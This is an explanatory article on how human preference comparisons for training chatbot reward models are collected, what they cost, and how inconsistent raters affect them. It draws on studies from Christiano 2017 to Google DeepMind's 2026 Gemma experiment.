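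Interviewing everyone would be too expensive, but researchers could ask for reasons only when a person's two answers to the same question conflict. If each answer has an independent 15% chance of being an error, about one repeated question in four would produce a conflict. Researchers could then show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. This could separate a slip from a change of mind, which asking the question a third time can't do. But people may make up a reason on the spot to defend whichever answer they favour that day, so their explanations may not be stable either.

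## Comparing chatbot answers: the price of training data from human raters

The kidney researchers could describe each patient with a few attributes. Nobody has such a list for chatbot answers, so a reward model has to learn what matters from raters' choices. This requires many more choices than any of the earlier cases did.

### From 700 comparisons to 1.4 million

RLHF began with simpler tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair.

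After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots that had access to the task's real score. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the Atari programs learned to play some games well, but one program never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula, from another 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

In a study by Christiano and colleagues, each comparison took three to five seconds. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. The computing cost about $25, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

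*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and rated its training data. To save time, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between 198,000 and 1.2 million. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model began to memorise them when the researchers treated them as separate examples.

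For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness. In the harmfulness comparisons, raters tried to provoke harmful replies from the chatbot and then picked the more harmful one. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data.

Meta went further with *Llama 2* (2023). Its raters wrote a request, chose between two answers, and recorded how much better their choice was.

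| Project | Task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 per game |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Helpful and harmless chatbot | about 162,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions | 198,000 to 1.2 million, from 33,000 rankings |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Chatbot | 1,418,091 |

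### Why text takes so many

The robots' real scores depended on distances, positions and speeds, so the reward model had only a few things to learn. For a chatbot, Lambert points out, a single number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, among other things. The right balance also depends on the request, since a short answer suits a factual question but can ruin a story. In the InstructGPT data, almost half of the requests were to write something, and others were for facts, ideas or summaries.

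If a rater picks an answer that is longer, friendlier and more accurate than the other, the choice alone doesn't show which of these features the rater cared about. The reward model can separate these explanations only if it is trained on many other pairs in which the features don't coincide.

Reward models also improve slowly as comparisons are added. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of comparisons doubled, so each gain of that size cost about twice as much as the previous one. Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons.

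Old comparisons become less useful as the chatbot changes. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their program for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it sometimes kept a rally going forever. To keep its comparisons up to date, Meta collected them in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models.

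As models improve, the two answers are often closer in quality, because both are more often good. In the Llama 2 data, the reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of raters' choices when they considered one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they thought the difference negligible or were unsure.

### What one comparison costs

In *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 examples it produced. The estimate covers only the raters' pay. At that price, Meta's comparisons would have cost $1.8 million to $2.2 million, before any vendor's fees.

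Simpler judgments are much cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, close to the seven cents for a kidney comparison. Chatbot comparisons probably cost more mostly because they take longer to read and write. The average example in Meta's data had about 800 tokens (words and word fragments), or perhaps 600 English words, and the rater also had to think of a request.

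Expertise raises the price again. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for specialists in another field. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes an offer of copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, it would cost about $33 in pay at the attorneys' rate, $14 at the other specialists' rate, and at least $3.75 at the copywriting rate.

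| Rater | Hourly pay | Cost of one comparison | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in the kidney study | $12 | $1.00 | $10,000 |
| Copywriter | $45 | $3.75 | $37,500 |
| Specialist | $170 | $14.17 | $142,000 |
| Attorney | $400 | $33.33 | $333,000 |

A small budget for human comparisons may buy nothing useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to summarise online posts, using an existing set of human comparisons that they priced at $1.30 each. Before this training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to a reference summary 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, worth $300, this fell to 20%. The model needed about 6,000 comparisons, worth $7,800, to recover its starting score, and reached 53% with 12,000. Two other models could barely summarise at the start, so their scores could not fall much, but they also improved very little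 on the first $1,000 of human data. AI-generated comparisons cost one or two cents each.

### The market for human judgment

The best recent figures on the market are for one company, Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluate models. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on a Mercor financial document. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

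Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a client pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a rater. Contractors received about $410 million for the half-year. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. If that held throughout, they earned an average of about $525 a week. An attorney at the advertised rate would earn that in 80 minutes, so most contractors must have worked few hours or for much lower rates.

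In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody, who runs the company, argues that demand for human expertise grows as models improve. Investors evidently find this plausible, but Foody has an interest in their believing it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

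None of this gives a total for the market, because Mercor has several large competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI. It also doesn't show how much money goes to comparisons, which are only one of the many kinds of work Mercor's contractors do.

### How often raters agree

Paying more doesn't guarantee that two raters will choose the same answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023), included in the table below, asked raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately and compared the results with a single overall judgment.

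| Source | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced the training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced none of it | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters and researchers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters, one overall judgment | 62% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters, helpfulness only | 69% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters, safety only | 67% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two researchers, helpfulness | 80% |
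| Banerjee and colleagues | Two researchers, summaries | 60% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each person independently finds it with probability p, then two people are both right or both wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under this model, 73% agreement implies that each person is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 75%.

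The studies used different tasks and instructions, so small differences between their results mean little. Banerjee and colleagues also used only 50 comparisons per task, which gives their figures a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

Some of the disagreement is carelessness. In Atari games, where the real score shows which clip is better, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found mistakes in 5 to 10% of human comparisons. These mistakes did little damage in most games but a lot in one. The chatbot figures imply higher error rates, of 16 to 25%, partly because chatbot answers are harder to judge than video games. These rates also assume that every comparison has a right answer, which is doubtful.

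In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had rated each pair. They found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have more than one cause.

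| Main causes of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | 16% | 0% |

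For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and either might suit the person asking. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the chatbot described itself in the first person as a database, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable readings. Even the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

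More votes won't resolve most of these disagreements, but they could show that people are divided. Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, though, which makes a 3–1 vote look the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way predicted almost as strong a preference when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at recognising pairs that divided raters.

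*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreements by whether they come from the material, the task or the raters. Clearer instructions help mainly with the task.

Developers can also raise agreement by working closely with raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project on training language models in which raters and researchers chose the same answer out of four only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. A later project gave raters detailed training and regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, its raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73%, so there was little room for improvement.

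But this kind of training may teach raters to predict what the researchers want instead of reporting what they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly its raters and researchers. The raters' preferences carried over to other raters to some extent. A reward model trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted 72% of those raters' choices and 70% of the remaining raters' choices.

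Raters may also lack the knowledge or time to judge well. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people doesn't show whether each person would give the same answer again.

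### What the rater thinks the AI can do

Two raters with the same values may choose differently because they expect different things of the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. In the clips that raters compare, the car completes both routes safely. The cliff road is the better choice for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and then drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

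Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −10 if it falls. If the car arrives with probability q, the expected value of the cliff road is 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is positive only when q is above one half. A rater who believes that q is 80% expects a value of 6 and chooses the cliff road. If q is really 30%, a car that follows the rater's choice gets −4 on average.

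Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge each choice by what the AI will be able to do after training. They proved for a simplified setting that if a rater misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained AI's performance falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future results count. If γ is 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the rater's error.

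In a simulation, an AI crossed a small grid with cliffs and sometimes took a random step. When half its steps were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated rater knew this, and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control. When none were random, it scored 7.9 if the rater knew this, and 3.5 if the rater believed half were random. With 10% random steps, however, a rater who wrongly assumed perfect control produced a better result than one who knew the truth.

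The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw neither video. All then compared faster driving with more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, however, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

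The argument plausibly applies to chatbots, though nobody in this study rated one. A rater who trusts a coding assistant may prefer its plan to rewrite a whole program, while one who has seen it break things may prefer a small repair. Comparisons may become outdated because raters formed their expectations using an older model. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the AI's known limits and regularly showing them what the current version can do. Both would add to the cost of collecting comparisons.

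### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need raters. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. It can even partly check a poem. In an example from Lambert's book, the user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters as often as the developer likes, at almost no cost.

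On this view, collecting human preferences is becoming less of a bottleneck, because more of a model's training can use rewards that need no human opinion. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI practises a task and software checks the result, to have the same effect. In July 2026, Mercor itself bought a company that designs these environments.

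Software can't test many important qualities. It can count the g's in a poem but can't tell whether the poem is any good. It also can't settle whether a chatbot should explain how to discipline a pet physically, one of the requests that divided Zhang and colleagues' raters. People must also check whether an automatic judge is reliable. Banerjee and colleagues used an AI model to score their results, and two of them labelled 100 comparisons by hand to find out whether they could trust it.

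Checkable tasks need human work too, because a person has to design the task and decide what counts as success. The Phoenix feature follows a writer called Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They spent hours on each task, inventing a request, writing an ideal answer and listing what made it ideal. According to the feature, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for this kind of work, because an advertisement or a financial analysis has no objective test like the ones for code.

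Developers may therefore need fewer bare comparisons per model while spending more on human judgment overall, so both views can be right. Mercor's growth fits this account, but it would also fit a boom in ordinary comparisons. Evaluation has also become a business of its own. Lambert notes that Arena, which ranks models by asking people to compare their answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

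### What outsiders can find out

According to Lambert's book, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. Published figures on the number of comparisons used to train a leading chatbot are therefore several years old, and Llama 2's 1.4 million may differ greatly from the number a developer buys today.

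One reason is that standard contract terms, as Lambert explains, often forbid buyers to release what they make with the data. Companies also normally keep private their instructions to raters, which determine what "better" means. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Raters often can't supply the missing information because they may not know which company they are working for; Katya's managers called it only "the client".

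According to Lambert, some data vendors have claimed customers they never worked with. Lambert also thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model, so a developer's total spending would not show how much human judgment went into its chatbot.

Evidence from 2026 shows that leading AI developers still pay people on a large scale to produce training data and evaluate models, and that expert time can cost hundreds of dollars an hour. It doesn't show how many comparisons the developers buy, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

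## Checking the raters of chatbot answers: inconsistency and swapped choices

Two raters who disagree about a chatbot answer may both be reporting what they really prefer. It is more troubling when one rater gives conflicting answers, as people did in the kidney studies. Chatbot developers can rarely check for this, because they usually show a rater each pair of answers only once. In 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. Also that year, Wu showed people the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and recorded whether they noticed.

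### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort inconsistent answers into four types, each with its own test and remedy.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Repeat the same item later | Leave the answer out |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Ask more carefully, for example about one aspect at a time |
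| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the item or misused the scale | Change the order of the items, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind | Ask about several related items and see whether the answers fit together | Give the rater time to think |

The tests overlap because a rater with an unsettled preference may also change their answer when a question is repeated. The researchers therefore have to consider what the question was about as well.

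None of these tests will catch a rater who consistently reads the question in an unusual way. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two chatbot answers were. Their judgments were very stable when they saw the same pair again after a delay, in reverse order. But agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each person may have had their own steady idea of what "similar" means. Finding such differences requires interviewing raters or comparing how different groups answer.

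### One greeting, three scores

The first dataset, PRISM, is described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots about topics of their choice. People rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the highest-scoring one continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message. Participants earned £9 an hour, which works out to a little over 20 pence for each of the 68,371 ratings, including pay for the time they spent on a survey.

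Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, so a gap of 15 is too large to come only from imprecise use of the slider. But in 71 of the 136 pairs, the prompts or replies differed slightly, which could explain part of the gap.

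Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs, chosen because their prompts were similar, even if the replies were not. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs of replies by different models to the same opening message, which probably make up most of the larger set. The researchers asked raters to judge each reply, so giving different scores to two different replies is not necessarily inconsistent.

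The strictest test used 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One rater said "Hello" to a chatbot, which replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't think of a preference that would explain this range, so they called the scores a non-attitude. People without an opinion gave similar answers in Converse's political surveys.

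Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, so the score may have depended on which the rater had in mind. This fits Slovic's account of constructed preferences. A third rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. A score of 47 for such an obvious failure suggests that the rater hadn't read the reply.

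Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57% is a share of these conflicts and doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The three scores for "Hello" also form three pairs, so one person may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

The classification also depends on judgment. The researchers looked for non-attitudes where they could find no plausible reason for a preference, and they considered greetings a clear example. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that rule.

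A person may also have given some of the repeated ratings at the same time, because after the opening message PRISM showed two replies from one model side by side, and these could be identical. They might score one copy lower because it added nothing, or because they thought they had to pick a winner. The three "Hello" scores must have come from at least two screens, since no screen showed more than two replies from the same model, but a greeting that is fine at the start of a conversation may be annoying later.

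### Asking again after three days

A cleaner test is to ask the same question again on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one reply using personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

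| First answer | Repeated comparisons | Same reply preferred again | Implied error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 74% | 15% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 59% | 29% |
| All | 75 | 68% | 20% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for agreement between two raters to two answers from the same person. The true rate of reversals is probably lower, because a person who first preferred one reply and later called the two "about the same" also counts as inconsistent. All of these figures are rough because they come from only ten people.

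The researchers responded by dropping the weak preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one reply. The remaining data were more reliable, but the researchers had paid for more than twice as many comparisons as they used.

People's general principles may be more stable than their choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years and showed each of them the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023. Although most now used AI far more often, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. However, they may have agreed partly because they were told that they had written it.

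The participants also talked to four chatbots at once, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated chatbot first in only 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They had no time to change their minds, so the mismatches must come from how the questions were asked or from carelessness. Lichtenstein and Slovic had reported similar reversals between choices and ratings.

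### The same request in different words

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. The 100 raters all lived in the United States and saw the requests but no AI answers. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of requests, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (36%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

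That figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs had meaningful differences. For example, one request asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the graphic version more harmful, and their appendix defines a rater as consistent if they scored it more than 15 points higher. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater made the distinction the researchers expected.

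The other three pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

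Many raters gave the two requests about an app very different scores, but the averages were almost equal because some found the first wording more harmful and others the second. In the reactor pair, the wording changed the average by 15 points, and one rater scored one request 100 and the other 0. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of effect in 1981.

Three pairs are too few to show how often this happens. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the decision about the reactor is open to question. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, while the second refers to maximising power output, which a rater without technical knowledge might take for ordinary engineering. The study also didn't repeat any request exactly. Some people would probably have scored the same wording differently on another occasion, so the gap can't all be attributed to the change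 in wording.

### When inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on a request. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same person's scores at random. A ratio of 1 means a person's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes. Most people had a ratio below 1, so their scores had at least some structure.

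The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, they describe 17 reversals with panels drawn only from the more consistent half and 11 with panels drawn only from the less consistent half, so the 18.6% may combine the two. They don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random.

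They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient, but the scale's upper limit could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people think that five requests become more harmful in equal steps. A lenient rater scores them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, with a variance of 200. A strict rater gives the least harmful one 100, the top of the scale, so all five get 100 and the variance is zero. The strict rater looks perfectly consistent only because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each person's overall variation only partly corrects this, because a strict rater still gives harmless requests low scores, which keeps their overall variation large.

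The ratio also penalises people for making distinctions. A rater who gives the mild cat story 40 and the graphic one 90 will look less consistent than one who gives both 100. Leaving out the "inconsistent" half may therefore remove raters who are lenient or who draw distinctions, along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model. Developers also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little of the variation between raters.

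### Defending an answer they had rejected

Wu's experiment used the choice blindness method, which psychologists have studied since 2005. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Bai and colleagues' public data. After half of the choices, Wu showed the person one answer on a new page with the message "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written explanation. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer the person had rejected.

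This gave 200 swapped trials. AI models, whose work Wu checked by hand, sorted the explanations into four groups.

| What people wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that matched the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that matched the answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

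People reported the swap in only 9% of trials. They may have noticed it more often, because Wu counted only explicit statements. Someone who noticed but assumed it was a technical fault, or didn't want to cause trouble, would count as having missed it. So would someone who only criticised the answer on the screen.

Missing a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. A person can choose an answer for a good reason, then trust the page to show it correctly. In more than a third of the trials, people described merits of an answer that was no longer on the screen. They must have remembered something about it, which suggests they had a reason for choosing it.

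The 42 trials in which people praised features of the answer they had rejected are stronger evidence of constructed preferences. Even these don't show that people would choose differently if they saw both answers again. Testing that would require repeating the comparisons, which Wu lists as future work. Real raters also work under different conditions, since many platforms keep both answers visible and don't ask for an explanation.

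Wu's participants could give specific reasons for a choice they hadn't made, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the recorded choice was right. This weakens the case for relying on people's explanations to tell a slip from a change of mind, an approach that seemed promising in the kidney studies.

### What wrong answers do to a reward model

Wu next tested how much raters' wrong choices weaken the reward signal. In each run, Wu took about 161,000 training comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of them, and trained a reward model. Wu then measured how much higher, on average, the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one in 8,552 unaltered test comparisons. For a model with 86 million parameters, this gap halved when 16% of the training comparisons were swapped; for one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%.

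Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, hardly changed. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If people choose A over B with probability p, and a random share s of their choices is swapped, A will win in the data with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. The table applies this formula with p = 90%. Its last column gives the fall in accuracy that Wu measured, apparently for the smaller model.

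| Share swapped | Choice rate in the data | Score gap | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

With 30% of the choices swapped, A still wins most of the time. A reward model trained on enough data will still rank A first, so its accuracy barely falls, but it will estimate a much smaller gap.

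A smaller gap does no harm if a developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers, because only their order matters. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a smaller gap means a weaker push towards the better answer.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would only partly restore the signal, because swapped choices shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. With 30% of choices swapped, the score gap between two answers keeps about 40% of its original size if raters would otherwise choose one of them 60% of the time, but only 18% if they would choose it 99% of the time.

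Wu's reward models also relied more on length as more choices were swapped. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 with 30% of the choices swapped. At 50%, the choices contained no information, and picking the highest-scoring answer worked no better than picking one at random. The reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

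Swapping the choices in the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than swapping those in the 30% with the largest. This is worrying because people make most of their mistakes on close calls. But ordinary mistakes on close calls should do less harm than Wu's test suggests, because Wu reversed every choice in the selected group, while a rater who guesses will still be right about half the time.

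These thresholds apply to errors added to data that already contained some. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original choices were already wrong. If 12% were wrong at the start and Wu swapped a random 16%, about 24% would be wrong in total. The experiment doesn't connect these percentages to the 9% of swaps that people noticed. People who missed a swap failed to spot a false record of their choice, but real training data record what the rater actually chose.

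### Is averaging enough?

Many researchers would accept that individual ratings are noisy and see no need for new tests. On this view, errors average out over thousands of answers, and better statistical models can deal with whatever remains. For example, a developer can add a reliability r for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳᵈ)

A typical rater has an r of 1. A rater who answers at random has an r of 0, which makes the probability of every choice one half, so the model learns nothing from their choices. A similar term for each question could reduce the influence of greetings and other items on which nobody has a preference.

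There is good evidence that averages can be stable even when individuals' answers aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences in each, the reliability was about 0.97 out of 1. In PRISM-X, ratings, rankings and stated willingness to pay all put the four chatbots in the same order overall, although one person's ratings and rankings often put different chatbots first.

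Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models could accommodate many of these inconsistencies, but argue that the four types of response still need different treatment. An answer with no preference behind it contains nothing to recover, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the wording stays the same. They also argue that inconsistent answers tend to be lenient, which a model that assumes symmetrical errors would miss. The harm ratings only weakly support this, because the end of the scale could have caused the pattern.

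The reactor requests are a better example. However many people rated them, the first wording would still score about 15 points higher than the second. Splitting the raters into random halves wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves would have read the same words. Other shared influences could have the same effect. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing material might all drift in one direction, for example, though nobody has shown this yet.

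A statistical model can correct for wording only if the data contain more than one wording, and it can estimate how often a person contradicts themselves only if that person has answered the same question twice. The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose would supply this information, so developers who prefer noise models also have a reason to run them.

The simplest test, repeating some of each rater's items, is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of them, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a chatbot comparison, it would add $650 to a $13,000 budget.

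They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, but that is optimistic. A rater who repeats their choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so in 12 to 19 of 20 cases. Twenty repeats are usually enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to tell a good rater from a mediocre one. With 100 repeats, the margin of error falls to about eight percentage points.

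Testing for the effects of wording takes more care. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a skilled person could write 1,000 reworded items in two to four hours, or at most about 14 seconds each. That seems far too little time to make sure a new version asks for exactly the same thing, when even their own reactor example is debatable.

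## Google DeepMind's Gemma experiment: picking the most informative comparisons

Repeating and rewording questions makes comparisons more trustworthy but adds to their cost. Developers could save money by asking only the questions that are most informative for the reward model, as the rental and car-rental programs did with their tables of attributes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this approach to train Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, as a chatbot. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their approach did as well as the standard method did with 200,000.

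At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, that would cut the cost from $260,000 to $26,000. But a larger AI model made all of these choices in place of human raters.

### Sixteen answers to each request

Under the standard method, which Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF, training starts only when all the choices are in. The new method works in rounds of 64 requests:

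1. Gemma writes sixteen answers to each request, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ.
2. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the reward model makes 100 separate predictions of how likely a rater is to choose the first answer over the second.
3. The program sends the pair with the most varied predictions for judgment.
4. The 64 resulting choices update the reward model.
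5. The reward model's scores update Gemma, which then writes the answers for the next round.

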